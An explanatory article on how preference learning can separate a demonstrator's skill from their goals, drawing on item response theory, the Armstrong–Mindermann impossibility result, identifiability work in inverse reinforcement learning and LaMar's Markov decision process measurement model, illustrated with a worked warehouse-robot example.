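# Separating a demonstrator's skill from their goals with psychometric models

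## Skill, goals and the basics of item response theory

Preference learning is a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm infers what people want from their actions or from which of two options they choose. Psychometrics is the study of how to measure people's abilities and attitudes from their answers to tests and questionnaires. The same ambiguity arises in both fields. An action that looks poor may be a clumsy attempt at one goal or a competent attempt at another, just as a wrong exam answer may come from a weak student or from a strong one who understood the question differently. Psychometricians have worked for decades on models that distinguish between such explanations. Few studies have used these models to infer goals, and most of the evidence for the models comes from students taking tests.

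A demonstrator is a person or system whose actions or comparisons serve as evidence of what they want, and a preference learner is an algorithm that infers what they want from that evidence. The demonstrator's goal is what they are trying to bring about. Their skill is how reliably they pick actions that serve their goal, whatever that goal is.

In an invented example of the problem, two people, P and Q, each steer a warehouse robot through the same 40 tasks. Each task has two routes, and a supervisor gives a point for taking the faster one. The faster route is also the safer one on 30 of the tasks but not on the other 10, perhaps because it cuts through an aisle where people are working.

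| Times each person took the faster route | Faster route is also safer (30 tasks) | Faster route is less safe (10 tasks) | Total (40 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 27 | 1 | 28 |
| Q | 21 | 7 | 28 |

P and Q have identical totals from the supervisor but behave very differently. The first 30 tasks are agreement tasks, on which the candidate goals of speed and safety recommend the same action. The last 10 are diverging tasks, on which the two goals recommend different actions. P takes the faster route nine times in ten when it is safe and one time in ten when it is not, so P seems to be pursuing safety skilfully. Q takes it seven times in ten in both cases, so Q seems to be pursuing speed with mediocre skill. Without the diverging tasks, P would simply look like the better driver.

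### How a preference learner models behaviour

An algorithm can only work with a goal in numerical form. A reward function assigns each state or action a number for how much it serves the goal. When driving, it might deduct a point for every second on the road if the goal is speed, or a hundred for every near miss if the goal is safety.

The reward function is one part of a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of making a series of choices under uncertainty. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the other parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. In the warehouse, the state would include the robot's position, its load and where the staff are, and the action would be the choice of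 route. A policy describes what a person does by giving the probability of each action in each state. The planner is the process, good or bad, that turns the reward function, which describes what the person wants, into that policy.

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a known reward function and searches for a good policy. Learning from demonstrations starts from behaviour. One approach is to copy the actions, such as turning right at a particular intersection, but the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) points out that this is of little use at an intersection the expert never visited. Another approach, inverse reinforcement learning, looks for a reward function that explains the actions and can guide behaviour elsewhere. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance,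 hills, safety and scenery, and it improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24 percent. As in the warehouse, the behaviour is ambiguous, since a driver who takes a longer route may enjoy the view or may not know the short cut. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* also warns that several reward functions can make the same policy optimal, and this difficulty becomes an impossibility result when the demonstrator's skill is unknown as well.

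Learning from comparisons requires less of people. The supervisor could show someone recordings of two robot runs and ask which was better. Developers of language models do much the same with pairs of answers, partly because judging two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The usual model for such data is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring option 1 to option 2 is 1/(1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))), where r₁ and r₂ are the options' rewards. This probability is 0.73 for rewards of 2 and 1 and also for rewards of 7 and 6, so comparisons can reveal differences in reward but not its absolute level.

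Real people do not choose the best action every time, so a preference learner also needs a model of imperfect choice. The common one is the softmax rule:

p(a|s) ∝ exp(βQ(s,a))

Here Q(s,a) (unrelated to the person Q) is the total reward a demonstrator can expect after taking action a in state s, with later rewards discounted. The choice consistency parameter, β, sets how strongly the rule favours higher-valued actions. Suppose one route is worth 1 more than the other to the demonstrator. The demonstrator then takes the better route with probability 0.88 if β = 2, 0.62 if β = 0.5, and 0.5 if β = 0.

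Most of the argument for borrowing from psychometrics depends on reading β directly as skill, but economists interpret the same formula differently. In the models that Rawat and Rust survey, each person always picks the best option, but their choices look random because the observer cannot see everything that matters to them. A low β may therefore mean only that the observer has left something out. For example, if Q were avoiding a noisy corridor that the task records do not mention, Q's choices would look inconsistent even if none of them were mistakes.

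### How item response theory models answers

Item response theory is a family of statistical models that explain each answer by the person's ability and the properties of the question or task, called an item. The data form a grid with a row for each test taker and a column for each item, with a 1 for a correct answer and a 0 for any other. Averaging each row gives a percentage score. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) stresses how much structure in the pattern of successes and failures is lost in these averages. It discusses language models on benchmarks, but the same is true of people, as the rows for P and Q show.

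The simplest of these models is the Rasch model. It works with the logit of a probability p, which is the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p), so that a logit of 0 means an even chance. In the Rasch model

logit p = θ − b

where θ is the person's ability and b is the item's difficulty. A person with θ = 1.5 facing an item with b = 0.5 has a logit of 1, which is a probability of 0.73. A person with θ = 0 has a logit of −0.5 on the same item, or a probability of 0.38.

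The two-parameter model adds a slope, because some items separate strong from weak test takers more sharply than others. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Item Response Theory*, write it in the form

logit p = aθ + d

where a is the item's discrimination and d is its intercept, so that the item's difficulty becomes −d/a. Take a = 2 and d = −1, which leaves the difficulty at 0.5. The person with θ = 1.5 now has a logit of 2 and succeeds with probability 0.88, while the person with θ = 0 has a logit of −1 and succeeds with probability 0.27. The gap between them was 35 percentage points on the Rasch item and is 61 points on this one.

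Applied to the supervisor's scores, the Rasch model cannot distinguish P from Q. Stanford University's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measurement for AI evaluation, proves that under this model the total score contains all the information in the answers about ability. Two people with 28 correct answers on the same 40 items therefore receive the same θ, regardless of how hard the items are or which ones each person got right. The two-parameter model could separate them because it weights each correct answer by the item's discrimination, but it would still rank them by how good they are at going fast.

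A hidden goal also violates local independence, which Chen and colleagues list among the assumptions. Local independence means that once ability is fixed, a person's answers to different items carry no more information about each other. But someone who has seen P pass up the faster route on one diverging task has good reason to expect the same on the next, even if they already know how able P is.

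### Matching the two fields

The proposed correspondence has four parts.

| In testing | In preference learning | In the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Test taker | Demonstrator | P or Q |
| Item | Decision | One choice between two routes |
| Ability (θ) | Skill (β) | How reliably P picks the routes that serve P's own goal |
| Answer key | Goal | The 40 routes that speed recommends, or the 40 that safety recommends |

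An answer key lists the responses that count as correct, and for a demonstrator it consists of the actions that best serve a given goal. The match with item response theory is partly an analogy and partly algebraic. With two options, the softmax rule gives a logit of β times the difference in value between them. This is the two-parameter model with β in place of θ, the value difference in place of a, and d set to zero. LaMar (2014), in *Models for Understanding Student Thinking using Data from Complex Computerized Science Tasks*, derived this relation while building a measurement model for sequences of actions. That model treats each state of a game as an item and β as the student's capability. Xu and Ji (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Measurement Model*, note the same connection to a standard psychometric model for questions with several response options.

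θ and β correspond less closely at the bottom of the scale. A test taker with a very low θ gets nearly everything wrong, whereas a demonstrator with the lowest possible β chooses at random, and so still serves their own goal half the time on a two-option task. LaMar points out that under the softmax rule, people may make mistakes in pursuing their goals but do not consistently act against them, so a success rate well below chance suggests that the analyst has the wrong goal in the model. P's 1 out of 10 on the diverging tasks is well below chance if the goal is speed.

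Comparisons also fit this scheme. The Stanford University chapter shows that the Bradley–Terry model is the Rasch model with a second competitor in place of the item. Both parameters then describe the options being compared, so the model has no parameter for the annotator. Measuring the annotator's skill requires restoring the factor β that multiplies the difference in rewards.

The last row of the table matters most, and LaMar's data from a science assessment show that it can matter with ordinary students. Students had to draw a food web, with arrows between organisms. About 54 percent drew the correct web. Another 9 percent connected all the right organisms but pointed every arrow the wrong way. They had no correct arrows under the official key, although they plainly understood what eats what. LaMar therefore wrote a second answer key for the reversed web and marked those students against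 it.

That was possible because somebody could write down both keys. In ordinary testing, the examiner decides what counts as correct before anyone sits the test, and measurement models rely on this. LaMar's model for sequences of actions treats the goal of the task as known and the same for everyone, and Xu and Ji point out that differences in people's goals may then be confounded with β. *Reading Cognition as Decisions Unfold in Words* (2026) also holds the goal fixed to infer how individuals differ in their actions and effort. Work on inferring goals has tended to do the reverse. LaMar observes that earlier studies of this kind estimated each person's goals and beliefs while giving everyone the same β. The warehouse supervisor needs to measure both goals and β.

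Test developers sometimes discover that an answer key is wrong, but they treat the error as a defect in the item. The Stanford chapter describes a check that flags questions that test-takers are more likely to get right if they score low on the rest of the test. Across nine benchmarks for language models, experts confirmed as many as 42 of the 50 most suspicious questions as invalid, some because of incorrect answer keys. The same check would probably flag the 10 diverging tasks in a warehouse full of drivers like P, since the most skilled of these drivers would score highest on the other 30 tasks and lowest on these 10. A test developer might then delete the only tasks that provide evidence about the drivers' goals.

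Psychometrics has a precedent from anthropology for working without an answer key. An ethnographer who interviews villagers about local illnesses knows neither the right answers nor which informants are well informed. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) introduced a model that estimates each informant's competence and the correct answers together. *Test Theory Without an Answer Key* (Batchelder and Romney, 1988) developed a more general version and found, with simulated data, that fairly small groups of respondents are enough to reconstruct the key accurately. A preference learner's position is more like the ethnographer's than a school examiner's. But these models assume that each question has one correct answer for the whole group, and they rate informants who agree with it as more competent. If most drivers in the warehouse want speed, such a model would recover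 speed as the key and rate P as incompetent on exactly the tasks where P was being careful.

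## Why behaviour alone cannot separate skill from goals

P's 40 choices in the warehouse look like a skilful attempt at safety. This interpretation depends on the assumption that P usually does what serves P's own goal, which an observer cannot confirm from the record of routes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that any person's behaviour is compatible with every possible goal unless the observer assumes something about how that person turns goals into actions.

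### Every goal fits the same behaviour

They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner returns a policy for any reward function, so it contains all of the person's competence, mistakes and biases. The person's actual policy is π = p(R), and any pair (p, R) that produces π is compatible with the behaviour. The observer sees only π and has to infer p and R from it, like someone trying to identify two numbers from their product, 12.

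To separate this problem from a shortage of data, Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows the environment perfectly and knows what the person would do in every state. Watching for longer would add nothing, because the observer can already predict every action.

For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π (Theorem 1). To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

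Suppose there are two tasks, one agreement task and one diverging task, and two candidate goals, speed and safety. Each task has two routes, so there are four possible policies. A planner assigns a policy to each goal, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 possible planners. P takes the faster route on the agreement task, which is also the safer one, and the safer route on the diverging task. Four of the 16 planners produce this behaviour if P's goal is speed, and four produce it if P's goal is safety, so an observer who thinks all 16 are equally likely learns nothing about P's goal. An observer who assumes that P plans perfectly can conclude that P wants safety.

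Some compatible pairs require no understanding of the person whatsoever. Armstrong and Mindermann call these degenerate and give three examples, shown here for P.

| Planner | Reward function | What the pair implies about P |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever P did, 0 for anything else | P is flawless, and wanted even the four less safe routes that P took |
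| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever P did, 0 for anything else | P got every choice wrong |
| Indifferent: produces P's policy for any reward function | 0 for everything | P wants nothing |

A robot built to help P would copy P's mistakes under the greedy pair, avoid everything P did under the anti-greedy pair, and have no reason to prefer any action under the indifferent pair.

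How bad could the wrong choice be? The regret of a policy is the gap between the best expected return that a reward function allows and the return that the policy actually earns. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues: whatever policy the helper follows, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half of the largest regret possible. In symbols,

max_R Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ max_{π′, R} Reg(π′, R)

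The reason is that a policy's regret under R and its regret under −R add up to the gap between the best and worst outcomes, so one of them must be at least half that gap. Suppose the helper chooses between two routes, one worth 1 to P and the other worth −1, without knowing which is which. The largest possible regret is 2. Choosing by coin toss has an average value of 0, for a regret of 1, and favouring either route makes the regret larger if that route is the bad one. This bound applies to the worst case over all reward functions, so an observer with good grounds for ruling out the worst ones can do better.

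### Why preferring simple explanations does not help

Most learning from data faces a similar problem, since infinitely many curves pass through any set of points. The usual remedy is Occam's razor, which favours the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the object. They argue that the degenerate pairs are among the simplest compatible pairs.

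Applying the planner to the reward function in any compatible pair produces the policy, so no compatible pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. But adding a few lines to a program for the policy turns it into a degenerate pair. The greedy planner is a loop that finds a maximum, and its reward function only checks whether an action matches the policy. If the simplest compatible pair takes 10,000 bits and the conversion takes 50, then a degenerate pair takes at most 10,050.

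A similar trick reverses the goal in any sensible account (p, R) of a person. Define the negated planner −p by −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R), so (−p, −R) produces exactly the same behaviour as (p, R) from the opposite goal, and describing it takes only a couple of extra minus signs.

But the length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible account of P is the one-character program "0" and every rival is enormously long. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by considering only "reasonable" ones, which they define as languages where conversions like those above add no more than c bits, for some c that seems intuitively low. How to define a reasonable language in general is a long-standing open problem, and they describe their main claims about simplicity as semi-formal.

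The argument also doesn't show that the sensible pair lies further from the minimum length than the degenerate pairs, which lie close to it. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it does, and give informal support. A sensible account of human planning would have to specify, for example, why irrelevant digits from a social security number shift what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and sometimes change their minds when someone argues with them. A sensible account is therefore likely to be complicated, but human behaviour is complicated too, and the sensible account could still be the shortest way of generating it.

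If so, Occam's razor might favour it after all, because under a prior that halves an explanation's probability with each extra bit, a ten-bit advantage gives odds of about 1,000 to 1. The negated pair is harder to dismiss on length, because whether "maximise R" or "minimise −R" has the shorter program depends on the language, not on the person.

Changing the measure of simplicity does not obviously solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the indifferent pair remains among the simplest if the measure also counts running time. Penalising only complicated reward functions fails because the indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward function, and penalising only complicated planners fails because the greedy planner is so short. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complicated would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but it would still allow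 hybrids that are indifferent in some states and greedy in the rest.

### Why more environments cure only the ordinary ambiguity

Reward functions are ambiguous even when the observer knows the planner, although the right data can reduce this ambiguity. For example, a driver might prefer route A to route B because A is more pleasant or because it ends nearer the next job. Let r be A's immediate advantage and f its advantage one step later. With β = 1 and a discount factor of γ, the softmax rule gives a logit of r + γf for choosing A. If γ = 0.5 and the driver takes A 73 percent of the time, the logit is about 1, which fits both r = 1 with f = 0 and r = 0 with f = 2.

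Observing a second driver with the same tastes but more patience (γ = 0.9) can show which values of r and f are correct. This driver would take A 73 percent of the time if r = 1 and f = 0, and 86 percent of the time if r = 0 and f = 2.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved a general version for demonstrators who follow a form of the softmax rule with a known β. With 5 states and 3 actions, for example, the reward function consists of 15 numbers, but the policy supplies only 10 independent probabilities, because the three in each state must sum to 1. This leaves 5 numbers free, which correspond to the unknown value of being in each state. Economists had found this limit earlier. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits it partly to Magnac and Thesmar in 2002, and notes that it holds however rich the data are.

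Observing two demonstrators can remove the remaining ambiguity about the reward function if they share that function but have different discount factors or face different transition probabilities. Cao and colleagues require the two decision problems to be "value-distinguishing", which roughly means that no shifting of reward between present and future can fit both demonstrators. If some reward function fits both, it is then unique up to an added constant.

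*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives an easier way to check this condition. For each action a, let T_a¹ and T_a² be the transition probability matrices that the two experts face, and let I be the identity matrix. Placing I − γ₁T_a¹ beside I − γ₂T_a² gives one block per action, and stacking these blocks vertically gives a single matrix. The experts' policies identify the reward function up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states.

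Rolland and colleagues also found a common case in which no number of experts is enough. It arises when part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of the demonstrator's actions and the rest of the state. In the warehouse, that part might be the number of incoming orders.

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) let the observer design the environments. Their method assumes that the demonstrator acts optimally and that the observer can set any transition probabilities. The observer first finds the best and worst states by offering choices between pairs of states, then offers a choice between remaining in some other state for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst. A demonstrator who is indifferent when the gamble has a 30 percent chance of the worst state must value the other state at 0.7, on a scale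 where the worst is 0 and the best is 1. Each experiment halves the range of possible values, so ten experiments narrow it to about 0.001. The observer can test many states at once, so the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states.

Amin and Singh recover the reward function up to its zero point and unit, which make no difference to optimal behaviour. But no experiment can rule out a constant reward function, under which every action is optimal. They also simulated a more realistic observer who could only add walls to a 10-by-10 maze. The best method that used a single maze misjudged at least one state's reward by more than 5, when the largest reward was 10.

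All of these results assume a fixed planner and fail without that assumption. In the example with two drivers, suppose the patient driver's β could be 1.8 instead of 1. Then r = 1 and f = 0 also predict that this driver takes A 86 percent of the time, so we can no longer use the second driver's choices to determine which values of r and f are correct.

Collecting behaviour from more environments does not help separate skill from goals if the planner can be anything. An analyst can treat all the environments as one large environment, with the current one recorded as part of the state. The demonstrator then has a single policy for the whole collection, so Theorem 1 still applies. In the counting example, n two-route tasks allow 2ⁿ policies and 4ⁿ planners. Of those planners, 2ⁿ produce the observed behaviour under speed and 2ⁿ produce it under safety, so the odds between the two goals stay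 even however many tasks are observed.

### Negative ability and the opposite answer key

In a softmax model of a choice between two routes, the logit is β times the difference in their values, so it stays the same if both β and the difference change sign. The same symmetry exists in testing, where a person with negative ability on one answer key behaves exactly like a person with positive ability on the opposite key.

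P took the safer route on 36 of the 40 tasks, so P's success rate against the safety key is 0.9, a logit of 2.2. The opposite key recommends the more dangerous route on every task, and against it P succeeds 4 times in 40, a logit of −2.2. P could be a skilled driver who wants safety, or a driver who wants danger but usually chooses against that goal. Both descriptions give the same probability to each of P's choices, and each has one parameter, so statistical criteria that penalise extra parameters cannot distinguish them.

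Item response models have the same symmetry. In the two-parameter model, the product aθ does not change if the discrimination a and the ability θ both switch sign. This is rarely a problem for examiners because they write the answer key, which determines which direction counts as higher ability. Psychometricians call this kind of restriction an identification constraint, which picks one solution among several that fit the data equally well.

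The natural constraint for demonstrators is β ≥ 0, which assumes that people do not systematically defeat their own purposes. This is plausible for most adults at most familiar tasks, but it does not come from the recorded routes. LaMar's advice to suspect the wrong goal when someone scores well below chance depends on this assumption.

Two competent people with opposite goals can act alike if they hold different beliefs. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker and holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has the two remaining tens. Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls his bet. She may want his money and judge from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and judge from his confidence that she will lose. Requiring β ≥ 0 does not separate these explanations, because Alice acts sensibly in both.

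Seeing the procedure Alice used might separate them, since it would show whether she consulted the cards or Bob's manner. But the observer would still need to know what each part of the procedure stood for. Variable names might make this clear in a computer program, but it would be much harder to establish in a brain.

### Choosing an assumption from outside the data

Some assumption about skill or goals has to come from outside the data. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and compare the problem to David Hume's argument that facts about what is cannot by themselves establish what ought to be. They point out that people constantly judge one another's motives and often agree, so they must already share some of these assumptions. Researchers still have to choose an assumption, state it and test its consequences.

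One reply to the theorem is that nobody needs to consider every conceivable planner. Research on inferring preferences has always restricted which planners it considers. Rawat and Rust say that inverse reinforcement learning and its counterpart in economics both assume the demonstrator maximises expected reward. Researchers can also restrict the possible goals. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) contrasts a setting where the reward function belongs to a known class and the demonstrator is arbitrary with one where the demonstrator belongs to a known class and the reward function is arbitrary.

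The way data is collected can provide information about skill. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot requests extra demonstrations that focus on particular features of a task. The model assigns people a high β on the features they were asked to attend to and a low β on the others, while keeping the same reward function. Analysts can also learn about a planner from tasks whose rewards they already know.

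A restricted family does not have to include a perfect demonstrator. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) require only an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible return, and they keep every reward function that respects all the limits. Suppose a driver takes the faster of two routes 8 times in 10, and the declared limit is 0.1. If the faster route is better by d, the driver loses 0.2d on average, so d can be at most 0.5. If the slower route is better by d, the driver loses 0.8d on average, so d can be at most 0.125. Adding another demonstrator may narrow this range but cannot widen it.

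Kim and colleagues tested the method in simulation on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one shortcut. They measured how far the truly optimal policy fell short under the reward function the method learned, so zero is perfect. This error fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with 20. The error of a standard softmax method fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, because it treated the routes demonstrators took most often as the ones they valued most.

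Someone has to supply the limits, however, and the guarantees hold only if the limits are true. If the slower route in the example were really better by 0.5, the driver would be losing 0.4 on average, and a declared limit of 0.1 would exclude the correct answer. Kim and colleagues suggest tuning the limits when they are unknown, but acknowledge that more principled methods are still needed. A constant reward function also satisfies every limit, because every policy is optimal under it. To avoid choosing one, they look for the reward function that best separates the demonstrators from a baseline policy. They assume that the baseline is much worse than the demonstrators, and this assumption also comes from outside the data.

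Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) showed in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that noisy comparisons can reveal more about a reward function than perfectly reliable ones. An annotator who never errs reveals only which option is better, but the error rate of one who follows the softmax rule also reveals by how much. With β = 1, such an annotator picks the better option 73 percent of the time when its reward is higher by 1 and 88 percent of the time when it is higher by 2. If an annotator's mistakes don't follow the softmax rule, assuming they do can give the wrong estimate of the difference in reward. Skalse and colleagues caution that human demonstrations rarely fit such formulas exactly.

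P's choices show how much can depend on the assumption. The table gives the ratio of the likelihoods of all 40 choices under the two goals, safety and speed. Each likelihood uses the success rates that make the choices most likely under that goal, among the rates the assumption allows.

| Assumption about P's skill | How much better safety explains the choices than speed |
|---|---|
| The same on agreement and diverging tasks | About 92,000 times |
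| Possibly different on the two kinds of task, but never worse than chance | About 40 times |
| Possibly different, and possibly worse than chance | No better |

If P's skill is the same on every task, the hypothesis that P wants speed allows only one success rate, 0.7, which fits neither kind of task. If the success rate can differ freely between the two kinds of task, the speed hypothesis can use 0.9 on the agreement tasks and 0.1 on the diverging ones, and it then fits exactly as well as the safety hypothesis. But a success rate of 0.1 would mean that P was systematically working against P's own goal. We can therefore let P's skill vary between the two kinds of task and still conclude that P wants safety, but only if we rule out that possibility.

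## Writing the choice model and fixing its units

To tell P from Q, a choice model needs a separate skill and a separate goal for each demonstrator. For a choice between two options, the simplest such model is

logit p = β_j (w_j · x_i)

where p is the probability that demonstrator j picks the first option in task i. The list x_i records how the first option differs from the second, for example in minutes saved and accidents avoided. The list w_j holds j's goal weights, which are how much each kind of difference matters to j. The dot product w_j · x_i multiplies each difference by its weight and adds up the results, which gives the gap in reward between the two options. β_j is j's choice consistency.

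Choices determine only the product β_j w_j. Suppose someone picks the first option 80 percent of the time, a logit of 1.39. This fits both a β of 1.39 with a reward gap of 1 and a β of 0.69 with a gap of 2. In the second case, the choice matters twice as much to the person, but they may choose the same way because they are less consistent. More observations would make the 80 percent estimate more precise but would not separate the two factors.

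### Goal as direction, skill as length

One way to split the product v_j = β_j w_j is to require w_j to have length 1, where the length of a list of weights is the square root of the sum of their squares. Then β_j is the length of v_j, and w_j is its direction. For example, a driver with v = (1.2, 1.6) has β = 2 and goal weights of 0.6 for speed and 0.8 for safety.

For P and Q, suppose the faster route is always better by one unit of speed, and is one unit safer on agreement tasks and one unit less safe on diverging tasks. P took the faster route on 27 of the 30 agreement tasks, a logit of 2.2, so P's two weights in v must add up to 2.2. P took it on 1 of the 10 diverging tasks, a logit of −2.2, so the speed weight minus the safety weight must be −2.2. The only solution is v = (0, 2.2), so P cares only about safety and has a β of 2.2. Q's logit is 0.85 on both kinds of task, so v = (0.85,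 0), and Q cares only about speed and has a β of 0.85.

We could not infer P's goal or skill from the agreement tasks alone. They determine only the sum of the two weights, so v could be (2.2, 0), (0, 2.2) or (1.1, 1.1), and the last has a length of 1.6 rather than 2.2.

The length of v also depends on the units of the features. If the analyst measures speed in hours instead of minutes, Q's speed weight rises from 0.85 to 51, and Q appears far more skilled than P even though their choices haven't changed. The ratio between the lengths of two demonstrators' v vectors is the same in any units if they have the same goal, but comparing lengths across different goals requires a common scale.

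It would be better to scale each demonstrator's weights so that the reward gaps across a common set of tasks have a root mean square of 1. On the 40 warehouse tasks, this gives a β of 2.2 for P and 0.85 for Q whether the analyst measures time in minutes or hours, consistent with their success rates of 90 and 70 percent on their own goals. This method is inferred from the algebra, and no one has tested it on demonstrators. It also assumes that P cares about a typical difference in safety as much as Q cares about a typical difference in speed. If Q cares only half as much, Q's true β is 1.7.

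### Which constraints are only units

Softmax choices depend only on differences in value, so Xu and Ji subtract the average value of the actions in each state. Three routes worth 5, 4 and 3 become 1, 0 and −1, and a driver with β = 1 takes them with probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 under either set of values. Centring doesn't change the predicted choices within a state, but the centred values no longer show whether one state is better than another.

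Economists often assume that they already know the reward of one action in every state. This constraint looks similar, but it is a claim about people, and Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". Suppose a driver whose battery is low can plug in or drive on. Plugging in costs the driver 1 in lost time, but driving on with a full battery later earns 2. Plugging in is better by 1, so a driver with β = 1 does it 73 percent of the time. An analyst who assumes that driving on has a reward of 0 at every battery level will miss the later benefit and conclude that drivers enjoy plugging in, with a reward of 1. Both accounts fit the data perfectly. But if the charger breaks and the drivers know it, they will plug in only 27 percent of the time, while the analyst will still predict 73 percent.

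Fixing the overall scale is harmless if everyone has the same reward function. Multiplying every β by c and dividing every reward by c doesn't change the predicted choices, so one constraint sets the unit for everybody. If demonstrators have different reward functions, the analyst has to fix a scale for each of them, and each of these constraints is an assumption about how strongly that person cares compared with the others.

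The constraint β ≥ 0 is also an assumption about people, and its effect depends on whether their goals can differ. If each demonstrator has their own weights, the constraint never worsens the fit and only determines which of two opposite goals the analyst reports. If everyone must have the same goal, the constraint can make the fit much worse. For example, if the shared goal is speed, the constraint would hold P's β at 0 on the diverging tasks, which explains the factor of about 40 in the earlier comparison of P's possible goals. LaMar keeps the constraint and expects estimates for students who misunderstand a problem to cluster near zero. An estimate near zero can therefore mean that a student chose randomly or had a different goal.

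The strongest of these assumptions is that everyone has the same reward function. If the shared goal is speed, P and Q have equal totals and both receive a β of 0.85. This estimate misses P's skill of 2.2, and the only sign of the error is that the model fits P's choices badly.

Analysts usually also assume that skill follows a particular distribution across people. LaMar uses a log-normal distribution, as do Xu and Ji, so log β is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ. LaMar chose it because it keeps β positive and because learning arguably multiplies skill rather than adding to it.

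This assumption matters most for people who make few mistakes. If someone picks the better option on all of 10 tasks, each with a reward gap of 1, a higher β always fits the choices better, so the choices alone give no finite estimate. With μ = 0 and σ = 0.75, the values in one of LaMar's simulations, the most probable value of log β corresponds to a β of 2.7. With σ = 1.5, it corresponds to 4.2. A single bell curve also isn't always realistic. When LaMar fitted a model of this kind to data from middle-school students playing a game about cells, the estimates of log β had two peaks.

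### The Markov decision process measurement model

The value of a step in a longer task depends on what the demonstrator will do afterwards. LaMar (2017), in *Markov Decision Process Measurement Model*, took this into account. The equations, which LaMar had worked out in the earlier dissertation, are

Q(s,a|β_j) = Σ_s′ p(s′|s,a) [ r(s,a,s′) + γ Σ_a′ p(a′|s′,β_j) Q(s′,a′|β_j) ]

p(a|s,β_j) = exp(β_j Q(s,a|β_j)) / Σ_a′ exp(β_j Q(s,a′|β_j))

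The first equation gives the value of action a in state s. It takes the immediate reward r, adds the value of the student's likely next actions discounted by γ, and averages over the states s′ that might follow. The second equation is the softmax rule.

An ordinary item response model would need separate parameters for every response in every state. Even noughts and crosses has 5,478 legal positions, each with 2 to 9 possible moves. LaMar considered it impractical to score every move by hand or to estimate so many parameters. Calculating the scores from a few rewards avoids both tasks.

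LaMar's main example is peg solitaire, in which the player removes pegs from a board by jumping over them and tries to leave only one. The player can also stop early. Finishing with one peg gives a reward of 5, each extra peg subtracts 1, and each move subtracts 0.1. LaMar worked backwards from the end of a small game, without the option to restart, for a weak player (β = 0.5) and a strong one (β = 2).

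| Moves left to win | Value of the best move, weak player | Value of the best move, strong player | Chance that the weak player makes a best move | Chance that the strong player makes a best move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 0.32 | 0.90 |

With one move left, a winning move is worth 5 minus 0.1 to both players. One step earlier, the best move is worth slightly less to the weak player, who is more likely to stop before winning. The difference grows with distance from the end. In this model, skill therefore affects choices directly, through the softmax rule, and indirectly, through the values. LaMar interprets the indirect effect as the ability to read further ahead.

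The scale problem remains, even though β now appears inside the values. If we divide every reward by 4, so that winning earns 1.25, and multiply the weak player's β by 4, to 2, then with one move left, a winning move beats stopping by 0.225 instead of 0.9. Multiplied by β, the difference is 0.45 in both cases, so the player's choice probabilities stay the same. Reaching that position is then worth exactly a quarter of what it was, so the same cancellation happens one step earlier, and so on back to the start. LaMar describes the problem as weak identification rather than complete non-identification, because changing β also changes the values. But the cancellation is exact when every reward is divided by the same factor that multiplies β.

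Some rewards must therefore be fixed, and LaMar fixes two. Setting the reward for winning at 5 is harmless, because every completed game ends with one final score, and raising all the final scores equally doesn't change any decision. Setting the penalty for an extra peg at 1 defines the unit of β. This is harmless if all the players care equally about pegs, but a player who cares half as much about everything in the game will be assigned half the β.

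The costs of moving and restarting can remain free parameters because the analyst can measure them relative to the cost of a peg. They belong to the direction rather than the length. LaMar interprets a high cost of moving as low motivation, so this part of motivation can in principle be separated from skill, at least for a whole group of players.

LaMar estimates the model in five steps:

1. Choose trial values for μ, σ and any free rewards, and pick nine values of log β that represent the distribution of skill.
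2. For each of the nine, solve the game by updating the values and the choice probabilities in turn until they barely change.
3. Calculate the probability of each student's recorded actions at each of the nine values, and take a weighted average.
4. Multiply these averages across students, and search for the trial values that make the product as large as possible.
5. Keep those values fixed and find the most probable β for each student.

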